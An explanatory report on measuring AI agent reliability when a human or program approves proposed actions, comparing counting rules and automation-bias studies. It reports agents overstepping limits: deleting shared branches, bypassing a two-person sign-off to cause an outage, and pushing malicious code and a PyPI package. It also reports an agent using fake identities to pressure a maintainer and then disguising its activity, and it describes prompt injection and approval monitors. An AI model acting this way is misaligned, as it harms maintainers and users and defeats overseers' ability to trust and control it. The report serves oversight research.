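# Assigning blame between AI proposer and human approver when measuring agent reliability

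## How an approval step works and what it records

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and spending money. Many agents stop and ask for permission before a consequential action. The proposer is the agent that suggests the action and waits. The approver is the person, or sometimes a second program, that allows, edits or refuses it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products on the market in April 2026 and found some form of this pause in 15 of them.

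When an approved action goes wrong, anyone recording the agent's errors has to decide whether to count it against the agent, the approver, or both. The agent's measured error rate depends heavily on this choice, even though its behavior is the same either way. For example, suppose 5% of an agent's proposals are harmful and the approver accepts every proposal. The agent's error rate is 5% if harmful proposals count against it, and zero if approval moves the error to the approver's record.

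### One proposal from start to finish

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's agent that writes and runs software for developers, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel line of work on a software project. Developers keep local branches on their own computers and share remote ones through a server, so deleting a remote branch can destroy a colleague's work. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete those. Anthropic objects that the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

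With an approval step, the software running the agent halts it when it tries to use the delete tool. In *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a framework for personal agents, the software then stores the tool's name, the arguments and a rationale, sends them to the user, and waits for a yes, a no or a modified version. If the user says yes, the agent continues from where it stopped. If the user says no, the agent gets a denial message and can try another route, so the records may show several proposals for one refused intention. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) adds a safeguard by saving the whole proposal as a snapshot and later executing that snapshot, so the command that runs is the one the approver accepted. This matters a good deal for assigning errors, because without such a safeguard an approver can be held responsible for a command they never saw.

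The approver judges a description of the action. Wang and colleagues found that this description is usually a single line of raw command text, but it can be anything from a bare "Allow this action?" to a full display of the changes to a file. In the branch deletion, a trained reader could tell from the command text that the targets are remote, but not who works on those branches or whether they hold work that exists nowhere else.

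An accurate description of one action can also hide a problem that earlier steps created. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right.

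They showed 80 volunteers proposals of this kind, along with more obvious violations and harmless requests. Each volunteer judged twelve proposals, half of them bad, on one of four screens. When the screen gave only a short description of the action, people approved 66 of 120 bad proposals (55.0%). When it also gave the exact command, the user's original restriction, the relevant history and the combined effect, they approved 29 of 120 (24.2%). Most of the improvement came from the extra facts. Arranging those facts better than a plain chronological log accounted for only ten of the 37 approvals avoided, a difference that chance could explain. With 20 people per screen, the exact numbers are imprecise, but a gap of about 30 points is hard to dismiss, and it means that approved errors are partly attributable to the screen.

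The person then decides, but the action they have in mind may not be the one the agent takes. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom described approving an action and then watching the agent do something different from what they expected. They recommend that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user intended. The branch case needs that separation because approval permits the delete command, but the user may not have wanted a deletion.

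After the action runs, people may not notice its effects until much later, if at all. The server deletes the branches within a second and reports success. Two weeks later, a colleague may return from leave and find their work missing. They may restore it from a copy on a laptop, and they may never mention it. If the branches really were abandoned, nobody may ever look for them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that an agent's actions can have effects that never appear in the code it produces, which is where much of the reviewing happens. Of the 203 developers they surveyed, 41 (20%) said they log or audit what their agents do.

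### What a log holds

Claude Code can export a log of approvals, and Anthropic's documentation lists its fields. Each permission decision produces an entry with "accept" or "reject" and the source of the decision: a one-time yes, a yes with "don't ask again", a setting or saved rule, a script, a dismissed prompt, or a no. If the action runs, another entry gives its duration and whether the tool succeeded, which means only that the command finished without a technical failure. No field records whether the proposal was a good idea, so the branch deletion would be logged as accepted with a one-time yes and successful, and a harmless deletion would produce the same entries.

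The recorded decision may not reflect what the approver did. If a user closes the prompt without answering, the log records a reject, though the user may not have judged the command at all. If the permission step rewrites the command before allowing it, the log still records "accept". The change appears only as a difference between the parameters at decision and at execution, and only if the operator has turned on detailed logging. A correction, which should count in the approver's favour, can therefore look like simple approval.

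In this report, a proposal is bad if carrying it out would cause harm or exceed what the user asked for. Every proposal then has one of four outcomes.

| | Approver allows it | Approver refuses or corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad proposal** | Approved error. The harm happens, but enters a record only if someone notices it and traces it back. | Caught error. The harm never happens, so nothing confirms that it would have. |
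| **Sound proposal** | Useful work. At the time, the log entry matches that of an approved error. | False rejection. The log entry matches that of a caught error. |

The log gives the column and leaves out the row. A little algebra shows how much that costs. Let *b* be the share of proposals that are bad, *c* the catch rate (the share of bad proposals that the approver refuses or corrects), and *f* the share of sound proposals that the approver refuses. Treating corrections as refusals,

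approval rate = *b*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*).

The approval rate depends on three unknown numbers, which are the share of proposals that are bad, the share of bad proposals that users reject, and the share of good proposals that they reject. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. If users never reject a good proposal, this could mean that 3% of proposals are bad and users catch all of them, so no bad action runs. It could also mean that 20% are bad and users catch 15% of those, so 17 of every 100 proposals are approved errors.

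Consequences can show whether a proposal was good only if the approver allowed it. If the approver refuses the branch deletion, the branches stay, and nobody learns whether anyone needed them. If the approver allows it, people may find out, but they notice obvious damage more often than subtle damage. Test sets that developers build from real use have the same selection problem. Anthropic assembled 52 real examples of agents overstepping their instructions from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes any overstep that an employee approved and nobody flagged. Experimenters avoid this problem by writing the proposals themselves, which is how Hossain and colleagues knew which half of theirs were bad.

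### Where the approval can sit

Deployed products commonly ask the user to approve each action, usually with an option to stop asking about that kind of action. Some agents ask for approval of a whole plan instead. Devin, a coding agent, has one checkpoint for the plan and another for the finished code. Approving a plan covers steps that the approver has seen only in outline. If the plan was to "remove stale branches" and the agent deleted remote ones, it is unclear whether the agent followed the plan. People seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Some of that gap may not reflect vigilance, since a user can reject a sound plan because they prefer a different design.

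With a standing rule, the person decides even earlier. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group set rules in advance for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions were still made at the moment of action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, a person had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Blame for those 15 is hard to assign because the person consented to a category and never saw the action.

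An approval step can also treat silence as consent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a scheme where low-risk actions run and are logged, high-risk actions wait for an explicit answer, and medium-risk actions trigger a notice and go ahead unless the user cancels within a short window, such as 30 seconds. A record of "approved" actions would then mix actions the user agreed to with actions whose notice the user missed.

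The approver may also be a program. In August 2026 Anthropic began making an automated checker the default for Claude Code on most of its subscription plans, partly because, it argued, people tire of approval prompts and stop reading them.

Finally, a person can let the agent work and review the result afterwards. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) lists this as one of four kinds of oversight work that developers do, alongside setting limits in advance, planning jointly with the agent and watching it live. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 52.3% check the result once the agent has finished. Later review cannot stop an irreversible action, but it is one of the main ways approved errors are discovered. It finds only errors in what the reviewer examines, so reading the finished code line by line will not reveal a deleted branch. Developers who review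 code carefully also do not always review actions carefully before approving them. Among those in Wu and colleagues' survey who closely reviewed most or all generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

### Four questions inside "whose fault?"

Someone who asks whose fault it is that the branches are gone may want to know who caused the loss, whose job it was to prevent it, who deserves blame, or what to expect next time. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and gives tests that separate cause, role and blame.

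For causation, they suggest counting a party as a cause if its behaviour was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The agent's command, the approval, the vague request and the server settings that let an agent delete shared branches all pass this test. The test is all-or-nothing by design, so it doesn't measure how much each one contributed.

Role responsibility concerns the tasks and duties that come with a position. The approver's role is to check. The agent has a task, but on Porter and colleagues' account it has no moral or legal duties, because it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person. They also hold that a role should be achievable with the support available, and the approver's may not be if they get only one line of command text and a few seconds. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human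 Interaction with Automation*, explain how an operator can carry the full duty of a role but contribute very little to the outcome. The operator may lack the authority to intervene, the system may be too opaque to judge, or intervening may barely change the odds of a bad outcome.

*What's my role?* (2024) treats causing an outcome as generally necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. It notes that someone who contributed nothing causally can still be legally liable, as an employer may be for an employee's actions. Porter and colleagues, by contrast, list causation as a condition of liability too. They also hold that an AI system cannot deserve blame, so on their account all of the blame for the lost branches must fall on people and institutions. If errors were recorded only against those who deserve blame, the agent's record would therefore show none, whatever it proposed.

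A reliability record has a different purpose, which is to predict how many of the next hundred vague requests this agent will turn into an irreversible action on shared property, and how many of those actions this approver will stop. Douer and Meyer similarly distinguish responsibility for one known outcome from a party's average contribution across future events, and argue that system designers need the average. When people divide blame into shares, giving more to the approver leaves less for the agent. Prediction doesn't require that division, so the branch deletion counts fully as evidence of both the agent's bad proposal and the approver's missed check.

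Several decisions depend on such predictions, beginning with how much autonomy to grant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests learning this from behaviour: if the user always approves web searches, stop asking about them. This treats approval as proof that an action is sound, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. Anthropic used outcomes to argue for automated checking. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically checked ones. These rates are much closer than an approval rate to what needs to be predicted, but they cover only flagged sessions, and people who keep manual approval may be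 doing different work. Developers also want more than a good record. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them grant more autonomy, more than half of those who answered called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

A company choosing between two models needs to know how often each makes bad proposals. Counts of actual harm also depend on how careful the approvers were, so a model that makes more bad proposals can look better if its reviewers are stricter. Developers can train an agent on the difference between its output and the user's correction, but if they also treat every approval as a good example, each approved error trains the agent to repeat it. A manager deciding how many reviewers to assign, and to which actions, needs the catch rate and the rate of false rejections, which a log of accepts and rejects doesn't contain.

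## Five rules for counting an approved error

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals in a month and 50 of them are bad. The approver rejects 30 of the bad proposals (60%), approves the other 20, and rejects no good ones. The next month the agent hasn't changed and again makes 50 bad proposals in 1,000, but the approver is busier, rejects only 10 of them (20%), and approves the other 40.

There are at least five ways to enter these two months in the records.

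| Counting rule | Agent's record, 60% caught | Agent's record, 20% caught | Approver's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** Charge the approver with every approved error | 0 | 0 | 20 errors, then 40 |
| **B.** Count every refusal as the agent's error | 3% | 1% | None |
| **C.** Charge the agent with executed errors only | 2% | 4% | None |
| **D.** Charge the agent with every bad proposal, caught or not | 5% | 5% | None |
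| **E.** Split each approved error in half | 10 errors | 20 errors | 10 errors, then 20 |

The agent was the same in both months, so any change in its record comes from the approver. If refusals count as the agent's errors, its error rate falls by two thirds because the approver stopped reading the prompts. If only executed errors count, its error rate doubles. If the blame for executed errors is split evenly between agent and approver, the agent's share also doubles. This suggests testing a measure of the agent by checking that it stays the same when only the approver changes.

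A useful measure also has to change when the agent's performance does. Blaming the approver leaves the agent's error rate at zero in both months, and would do so even if all 1,000 proposals were bad. Under Rule D, which counts every bad proposal, the rate would rise from 5% to 10% if bad proposals doubled to 100. Rule D is the only one of the five whose result depends on the agent's performance and not on the approver's.

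The test applies to the approver's record too. Suppose the agent's bad proposals double and the approver still catches 60% of them. Under rule A, the approver's errors rise from 20 to 40, just as they did when the approver's attention lapsed, so a manager can't tell from this count whether the agent got worse or the approver became less attentive. The catch rate distinguishes the two cases because it stays at 60% if the agent gets worse but drops to 20% if the approver's attention lapses.

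Hossain and colleagues produced a real version of this table when they tested an automated approver. They put two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, through 120 runs each in which planted text tried to mislead the agent. In one setting every proposal was approved, and in the other a monitoring program blocked suspicious ones. Llama made an unsafe proposal in 58 runs in both settings, but unsafe actions took effect in 52 runs without the monitor and 6 with it. Qwen made an unsafe proposal in 64 runs, and unsafe actions took effect in 58 without the monitor and 7 with it. Someone who counted only executed errors, and compared Llama with the monitor to Qwen without it, would get error rates of 5% and 48%, although the models made unsafe proposals in 48% and 53% of runs.

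### What can be said for each rule

The best argument for charging the approver is that the approver agreed to take responsibility for the code. Under the Linux kernel's documented rules, an AI agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contribution. A person must add it, review all the AI-generated code, and take full responsibility for the contribution. This seems sensible for a project that accepts code from strangers, because the maintainers can't inspect everyone's tools and need somebody to answer for the result.

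Rule A can't produce an error rate for the tool, though the kernel developers don't need one. The rule also depends on there being an approver who had a real chance to see the problem. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, bypassed a required two-person sign-off and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for roughly thirteen hours. Nobody approved that action, so the error can't be assigned to anyone under rule A.

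Counting refusals requires no later grading because the log already contains them. The person who refuses also often knows things about the task that a later grader wouldn't. If one approver with steady habits reviews two agents and hardly ever refuses a sound proposal, the agent with twice as many refusals probably makes about twice as many bad proposals.

But approvers also refuse sound proposals. If the approver in the example refuses 2% of the 950 sound ones, that adds 19 refusals, and the agent's error rate under rule B becomes 4.9% in the first month. This is almost exactly right, but only because the 19 sound proposals refused happen to offset nearly all of the 20 bad ones approved. In the second month the rate is 2.9%. With a nervous approver who catches 60% of bad proposals but refuses 10% of sound ones, it would be 12.5%. Because there are 19 sound proposals for every bad one, a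 small change in how often the approver refuses sound ones can affect the measured rate more than a large change in the agent's reliability.

Better screens can have this effect too. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers who saw only a short description refused 10 of 120 harmless requests, while those who saw the fullest display refused 17 of 120. If approvers in our example behaved the same way, the agent's error rate under rule B would be about 10% with the poor screen and 17% with the good one, even though the good one let through fewer than half as many bad proposals. Half of the study's requests were bad, which may have made people quicker to refuse than they would be at work, so the exact figures shouldn't carry over. Even so, under rule B, an operator who helps people review more carefully makes the agent look worse.

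For over a decade from 2014, California used a rule much like rule B, requiring companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) defines a disengagement as a safety driver taking control because of a technology failure or other concern. In the same notice, the DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. The warning was justified, because test drivers initiated more than 80% of the disengagements analysed in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021), either because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or because they didn't trust the car enough to wait. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also points out that the rate may fall as drivers come to trust a vehicle, even if the system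 hasn't changed, as in the earlier drop from 3% to 1%.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, add that some errors are never counted because neither the car nor the driver recognises the danger and, by luck, nothing happens. They also argue that a better car probably makes its driver worse at stepping in, since the driver trusts it more and pays less attention. If so, assuming a constant catch rate can't fix the measure, because the catch rate changes with the reliability being measured.

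California has now dropped the reports because, according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, they gave no meaningful safety insight and mixed in precautionary and routine interventions. Companies had pushed for the change, partly to escape a reporting burden, but Zhao and colleagues, who had no such interest, had reached much the same view six years earlier. Under the new rules, a takeover counts only if the driver was responding to a malfunction that kept the system from driving reliably. This removes many false rejections but doesn't help when the driver misses a malfunction.

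The case for counting executed errors is that they are the ones that hurt people. A bank deciding whether an agent may access customer accounts should care about the 2% or the 4%, because customers will be affected by the agent and its approver together. For this reason, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose assessing the whole deployment, including the model, its tools, its credentials and its controls. If an institution claims that a person approves every important action, but the logs show that approvers accept proposals reflexively, the claim fails however good the model is.

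Recording a deployment's reliability figure as the agent's own is misleading, because that figure can depend heavily on the human reviewer. *READY or Not* (2026) kept the agents' results fixed and lowered only the assumed success rate of human review, from 90% to 80%. The average share of cases that had to go to a person rose by 23 percentage points, and no arrangement that let an agent handle any cases alone exceeded 77.5% reliability.

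An even split has some appeal when little is known about what happened. The harm needed both a bad proposal and an approval, so neither party can put all the blame on the other. The shares also add up to the number of harms, which helps when dividing a bill. Under rule D, with the approver's misses recorded separately, the first month produces 50 entries for the agent and 20 for the approver from 20 harms. Those counts are fine for prediction but useless for dividing costs. But half is an arbitrary share, and the approver gets it whether the missed deletion was obvious or concealed by the screen.

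### Where a caught error goes

The best argument for counting every bad proposal is that a caught error is still evidence about the agent. An incident from July 2026 illustrates this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

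A rule that counts only approved errors would not count this submission, whether it charges the approver or splits the error between approver and agent. A rule that counts only executed errors would also leave out the submission, but it would count the fake identities, because the agent needed nobody's permission to create them. Rule D counts the submission as one bad proposal, and would have done so even if a careless maintainer had approved it. Anyone deciding whether to let this agent work on another project needs that information. The maintainer had also never agreed to supervise AISI's agent, so the argument for blaming approvers because they accepted that duty would have been weak even if the maintainer had merged the code.

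Anthropic describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. PyPI publishes packages without requiring a person to approve them, so a published package would count as an executed error. The refused code submission would not, though this difference comes from how the two sites accept software.

Public incident records mostly omit caught errors. Wang, Zhu and colleagues screened 950 candidate incidents from two databases and excluded 52 because the agent had caused no actual failure or harm. This was reasonable for a study of failures, but anyone who uses such a collection to compare agents is applying something like rule C.

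### Limits of counting every bad proposal

Rule D requires somebody to know which proposals were bad. Approved errors are the hard part, because many of them go unnoticed. Let *b* again be the share of proposals that are bad and *c* the catch rate, and let *d* be the share of approved errors that people later discover. If every caught error enters the record, and no sound proposal does by mistake, then

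recorded error rate = *b*[*c* + (1 − *c*)*d*].

With *b* at 5% and half of the approved errors discovered, the agent's rate is 4% in the first month and 3% in the second. The agent appears to have improved because the approver got worse, which is a milder form of the problem with rule B. The rate stays at 5% only if people discover every approved error. So a company can adopt rule D in its policy and still mostly count refusals, unless it looks for the missed errors, for example by having someone grade a random sample of approved actions.

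The agent may also respond to its approver's refusals. Suppose it retries each refused bad proposal once in a slightly different form. In the first month, 30 refusals lead to 30 extra bad proposals, for a total of 80 bad proposals in 1,030, or 7.8%. In the second month, there are only 10 refusals, so the total is 60 in 1,010, or 5.9%. The stricter approver makes the agent look worse even under rule D. Counting each intended action once, however many times the agent proposes it, returns the rate to 5% in both months.

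That repair doesn't work if the agent learns what its approver lets through and changes what it attempts. In the AISI incident, when someone publicly challenged the code submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to appear harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Hossain and colleagues' experiment can't show how common this is, because they replayed the same run up to the first checkpoint in both settings. If an agent does adapt, its share of bad proposals reflects its behavior with a particular approver, so a fair comparison would give every agent the same approver.

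An operator also can't tell from the share of bad proposals how much checking an agent will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed a person to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

### What counts as one error

Each rule also requires a decision about what to count. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, but said these clustered into a few connected behaviours and were not separate incidents. About 8% of runs therefore contained an unsanctioned action, but calculating a rate per action would require the total number of actions the agents took. The rate per run also varied by model, with unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35.

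A low error rate per proposal can still mean a high chance of error over a long task. If 5% of proposals are bad, independently of one another, a task with 20 proposals has a 64% chance of containing at least one bad one. The chance that at least one gets through is about 33% if the approver catches 60% of bad proposals, and about 56% if the approver catches 20%. Errors in real tasks are often not independent, since an agent that misreads a file early on may make ten bad proposals because of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes repeated exposure, measured by the chance of failure per opportunity, from cascades, measured by tracing which later events depended on the original error. Recording both the number of bad proposals and the number of original mistakes can show whether an agent errs often, or errs rarely but fails to recover.

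Harm from a series of separately approved steps is harder to count, because each proposal may look fine on its own. In the invoice example, a grader who judges each step alone may pass both the copying and the sending, and so record nothing under rule D. Hossain and colleagues' monitoring program detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 of 80 when they removed its memory of those steps. A grader who reads proposals one at a time could miss such violations too.

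Counting the whole sequence as one agent error seems fairest. The approver's miss belongs at the first step where the screen showed enough to reveal the problem. If no screen did, the approver had no visible problem to catch, and the case should stay out of the catch rate.

When one approval covers many actions, it makes more sense to count the agent's record in actions and the approver's in decisions, and to keep errors under standing permissions in a separate column. If a user answers "yes, and don't ask again" to a delete command and the agent then deletes 200 files, 10 of them wrongly, the agent has made ten errors. The approver made one decision, which may have been a poor one, and never reviewed the ten bad deletions. Recording ten misses would make the approver seem inattentive when the real fault was a permission that was too broad. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that how much an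 agent does between points of human involvement is a property of the deployment. If every wrong action counted as an approver's miss, two companies running the same model could therefore report very different approver records just because one asks for approval more often.

An edit should count as a catch only if the original proposal was bad. Suppose that 12 of the 30 catches in the first month were corrections, where the approver fixed the command and let it run. If the log records these as acceptances, the agent's error rate under rule B is 1.8% instead of 3%. But many edits have nothing to do with safety, such as renaming a file or changing the tone of an email. Counting those as caught errors would overstate the agent's error rate and make the approver look more effective. If an approver introduces a new error while editing, that error counts against the approver alone.

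Severity can matter more than any of this. Suppose 45 of the 50 bad proposals would each do one unit of damage and the other five would each do 100. An approver who catches all five severe errors and 25 minor ones lets through 20 units of damage, while one who catches 30 minor errors and misses all five severe ones lets through 515. Both have a catch rate of 60%, and both leave the agent with 20 executed errors. Weighting errors by severity captures the difference, provided the weights don't depend on what the approver did. AISI rated each event by its potential harm, so the malicious code submission could receive a high rating even though the maintainer rejected it.

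## How often people follow wrong automated advice

An approver's catch rate depends partly on how far the machine's suggestion sways their judgement. This influence is called automation bias, and *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research that came before the medical studies. The bias produces two kinds of mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines errors of commission as following wrong advice, and errors of omission as missing a problem that the system didn't flag. A user makes an error of commission by approving an agent's command to delete the wrong files, and an error of omission by assuming that a harmful command is safe because a security scanner shows no warning beside it.

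*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) defines commission more narrowly, counting it only when someone gives up a correct judgement for an incorrect automated one. This matters for blame because wrong advice doesn't change the result for someone who would have been wrong anyway.

The main explanation for why people follow wrong automated advice is how they allocate their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military attributed both complacency and uncritical acceptance to this, according to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Someone with several things to watch will spend less time on the one a machine seems to be handling. This usually works because the machine is usually right, but when it is wrong, the person hasn't looked at the information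 that would have revealed the error.

Eye tracking supports this account for errors of omission. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to mark a cancer. In those cases they also fixed their eyes on the images less often and for less time.

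### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers usually measure how often people follow wrong advice by writing some wrong advice themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying mammograms. The radiologists thought the ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

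| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | nearly 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are large, but they compare wrong advice with right advice. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with radiologists reading alone. If an inexperienced reader would have rated half of the mammograms correctly without help, right advice raised accuracy by 30 points and wrong advice lowered it by 30. Without that baseline, it is also hard to rule out that the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to rate.

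In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked harmless features. On the scans with these false marks, inexperienced readers gave the rating "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Nine readers are too few to show how much experience protects against wrong advice, but the wrong advice clearly harmed the inexperienced readers' performance.

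Wrong AI advice can mislead even doctors trained to question it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. The other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Physicians with the error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and got their first-choice diagnosis right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73.3% and 76.1% for those with the flawed set.

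Those averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors didn't affect the other three, the 14-point gap in first-choice diagnoses becomes about 29 points on the three misleading cases. Consulting the model was also optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss among people who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

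The largest experiment used a task closer to routine approval. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, but that the researchers had written themselves. Each worker saw ten tables, each with one suggested value, and decided whether the value was correct. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of those had wrong suggestions.

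Workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of values from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for which values counted, even though the rules appeared on every screen. An approver's catch rate can therefore change a lot when the machine starts making a different kind of mistake. Nobody in this experiment did the task without a suggestion, so it can't show how many misses the AI's suggestions caused.

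### How many misses the advice causes

Planted errors let researchers control the mistakes, but they also make the system look much worse than most people would tolerate. Dratsch's imaginary product was wrong in 30% of the test cases, and the altered ChatGPT recommendations were wrong in half the cases. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used a system's own mistakes instead. In that study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

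The system was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians ended up with a wrong answer in 61 of those. In 44 of the 61, the physician had already been wrong before seeing the advice. In the other 17, the advice led them to give up a right answer. Someone who saw only the final answers would know that the physicians missed two thirds of the system's errors and might blame automation bias for all 61 misses, when most happened because the physician didn't know the answer to a difficult question.

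The same 17 reversals also show why published rates of automation bias differ so much. They amount to 2% of all decisions, 18% of decisions in which the system was wrong, and 35% of decisions in which the system was wrong and the physician had started out right. The 35% figure best describes how easily wrong advice sways people who know the answer. The 2% figure also depends on how often the system errs, so it would fall if the system improved, even if people were just as easy to mislead.

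In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI predictions. They counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone followed a wrong prediction across the threshold. This is the most quoted recent figure from pathology, and it is a share of all assisted estimates, not just those where the AI was wrong. In 29 other estimates, a right prediction corrected an expert's mistake. By this measure, the AI predictions caused slightly more errors than they corrected, although they brought the experts' estimates closer to the true percentages on average.

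Some of those 38 switches may have been unrelated to the AI. Pathologists often disagree about tumour percentages, and one who repeats an estimate near 25% after two weeks could easily end up on the other side of 25%. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often this happens.

When a system is very accurate, the cases where people follow its wrong advice can be a tiny share of all decisions. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which the model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Readers adopted a wrong prediction to the patient's potential detriment in 12 of them. That is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of the wrong predictions, and the 10% is the figure to compare with an approver's miss rate.

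### Studies that find little bias

Some studies find no automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. The tally is rough because their list of nine includes one study twice, but their explanation for the split is plausible. Most of the positive results came from crowd workers judging matters they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, or from experts doing tasks outside their work. The bias was much weaker when experts did a familiar task, and all four studies that found none tested experts on tasks from their own field.

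Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because Dratsch's radiologists were reading mammograms, and even those with a decade of experience did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. But experts don't always do what the machine suggests. Rosbach's pathologists crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 estimates, and were reluctant to do so whether it was right or wrong. The physicians in Chanda's study resisted wrong advice in 65% of the cases they had initially judged correctly, and accepted correct advice in 64% of the cases they had initially judged incorrectly.

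### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Checking automated advice has to take little effort compared with doing the task oneself. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research reporting that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easy to verify, but can otherwise increase it. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

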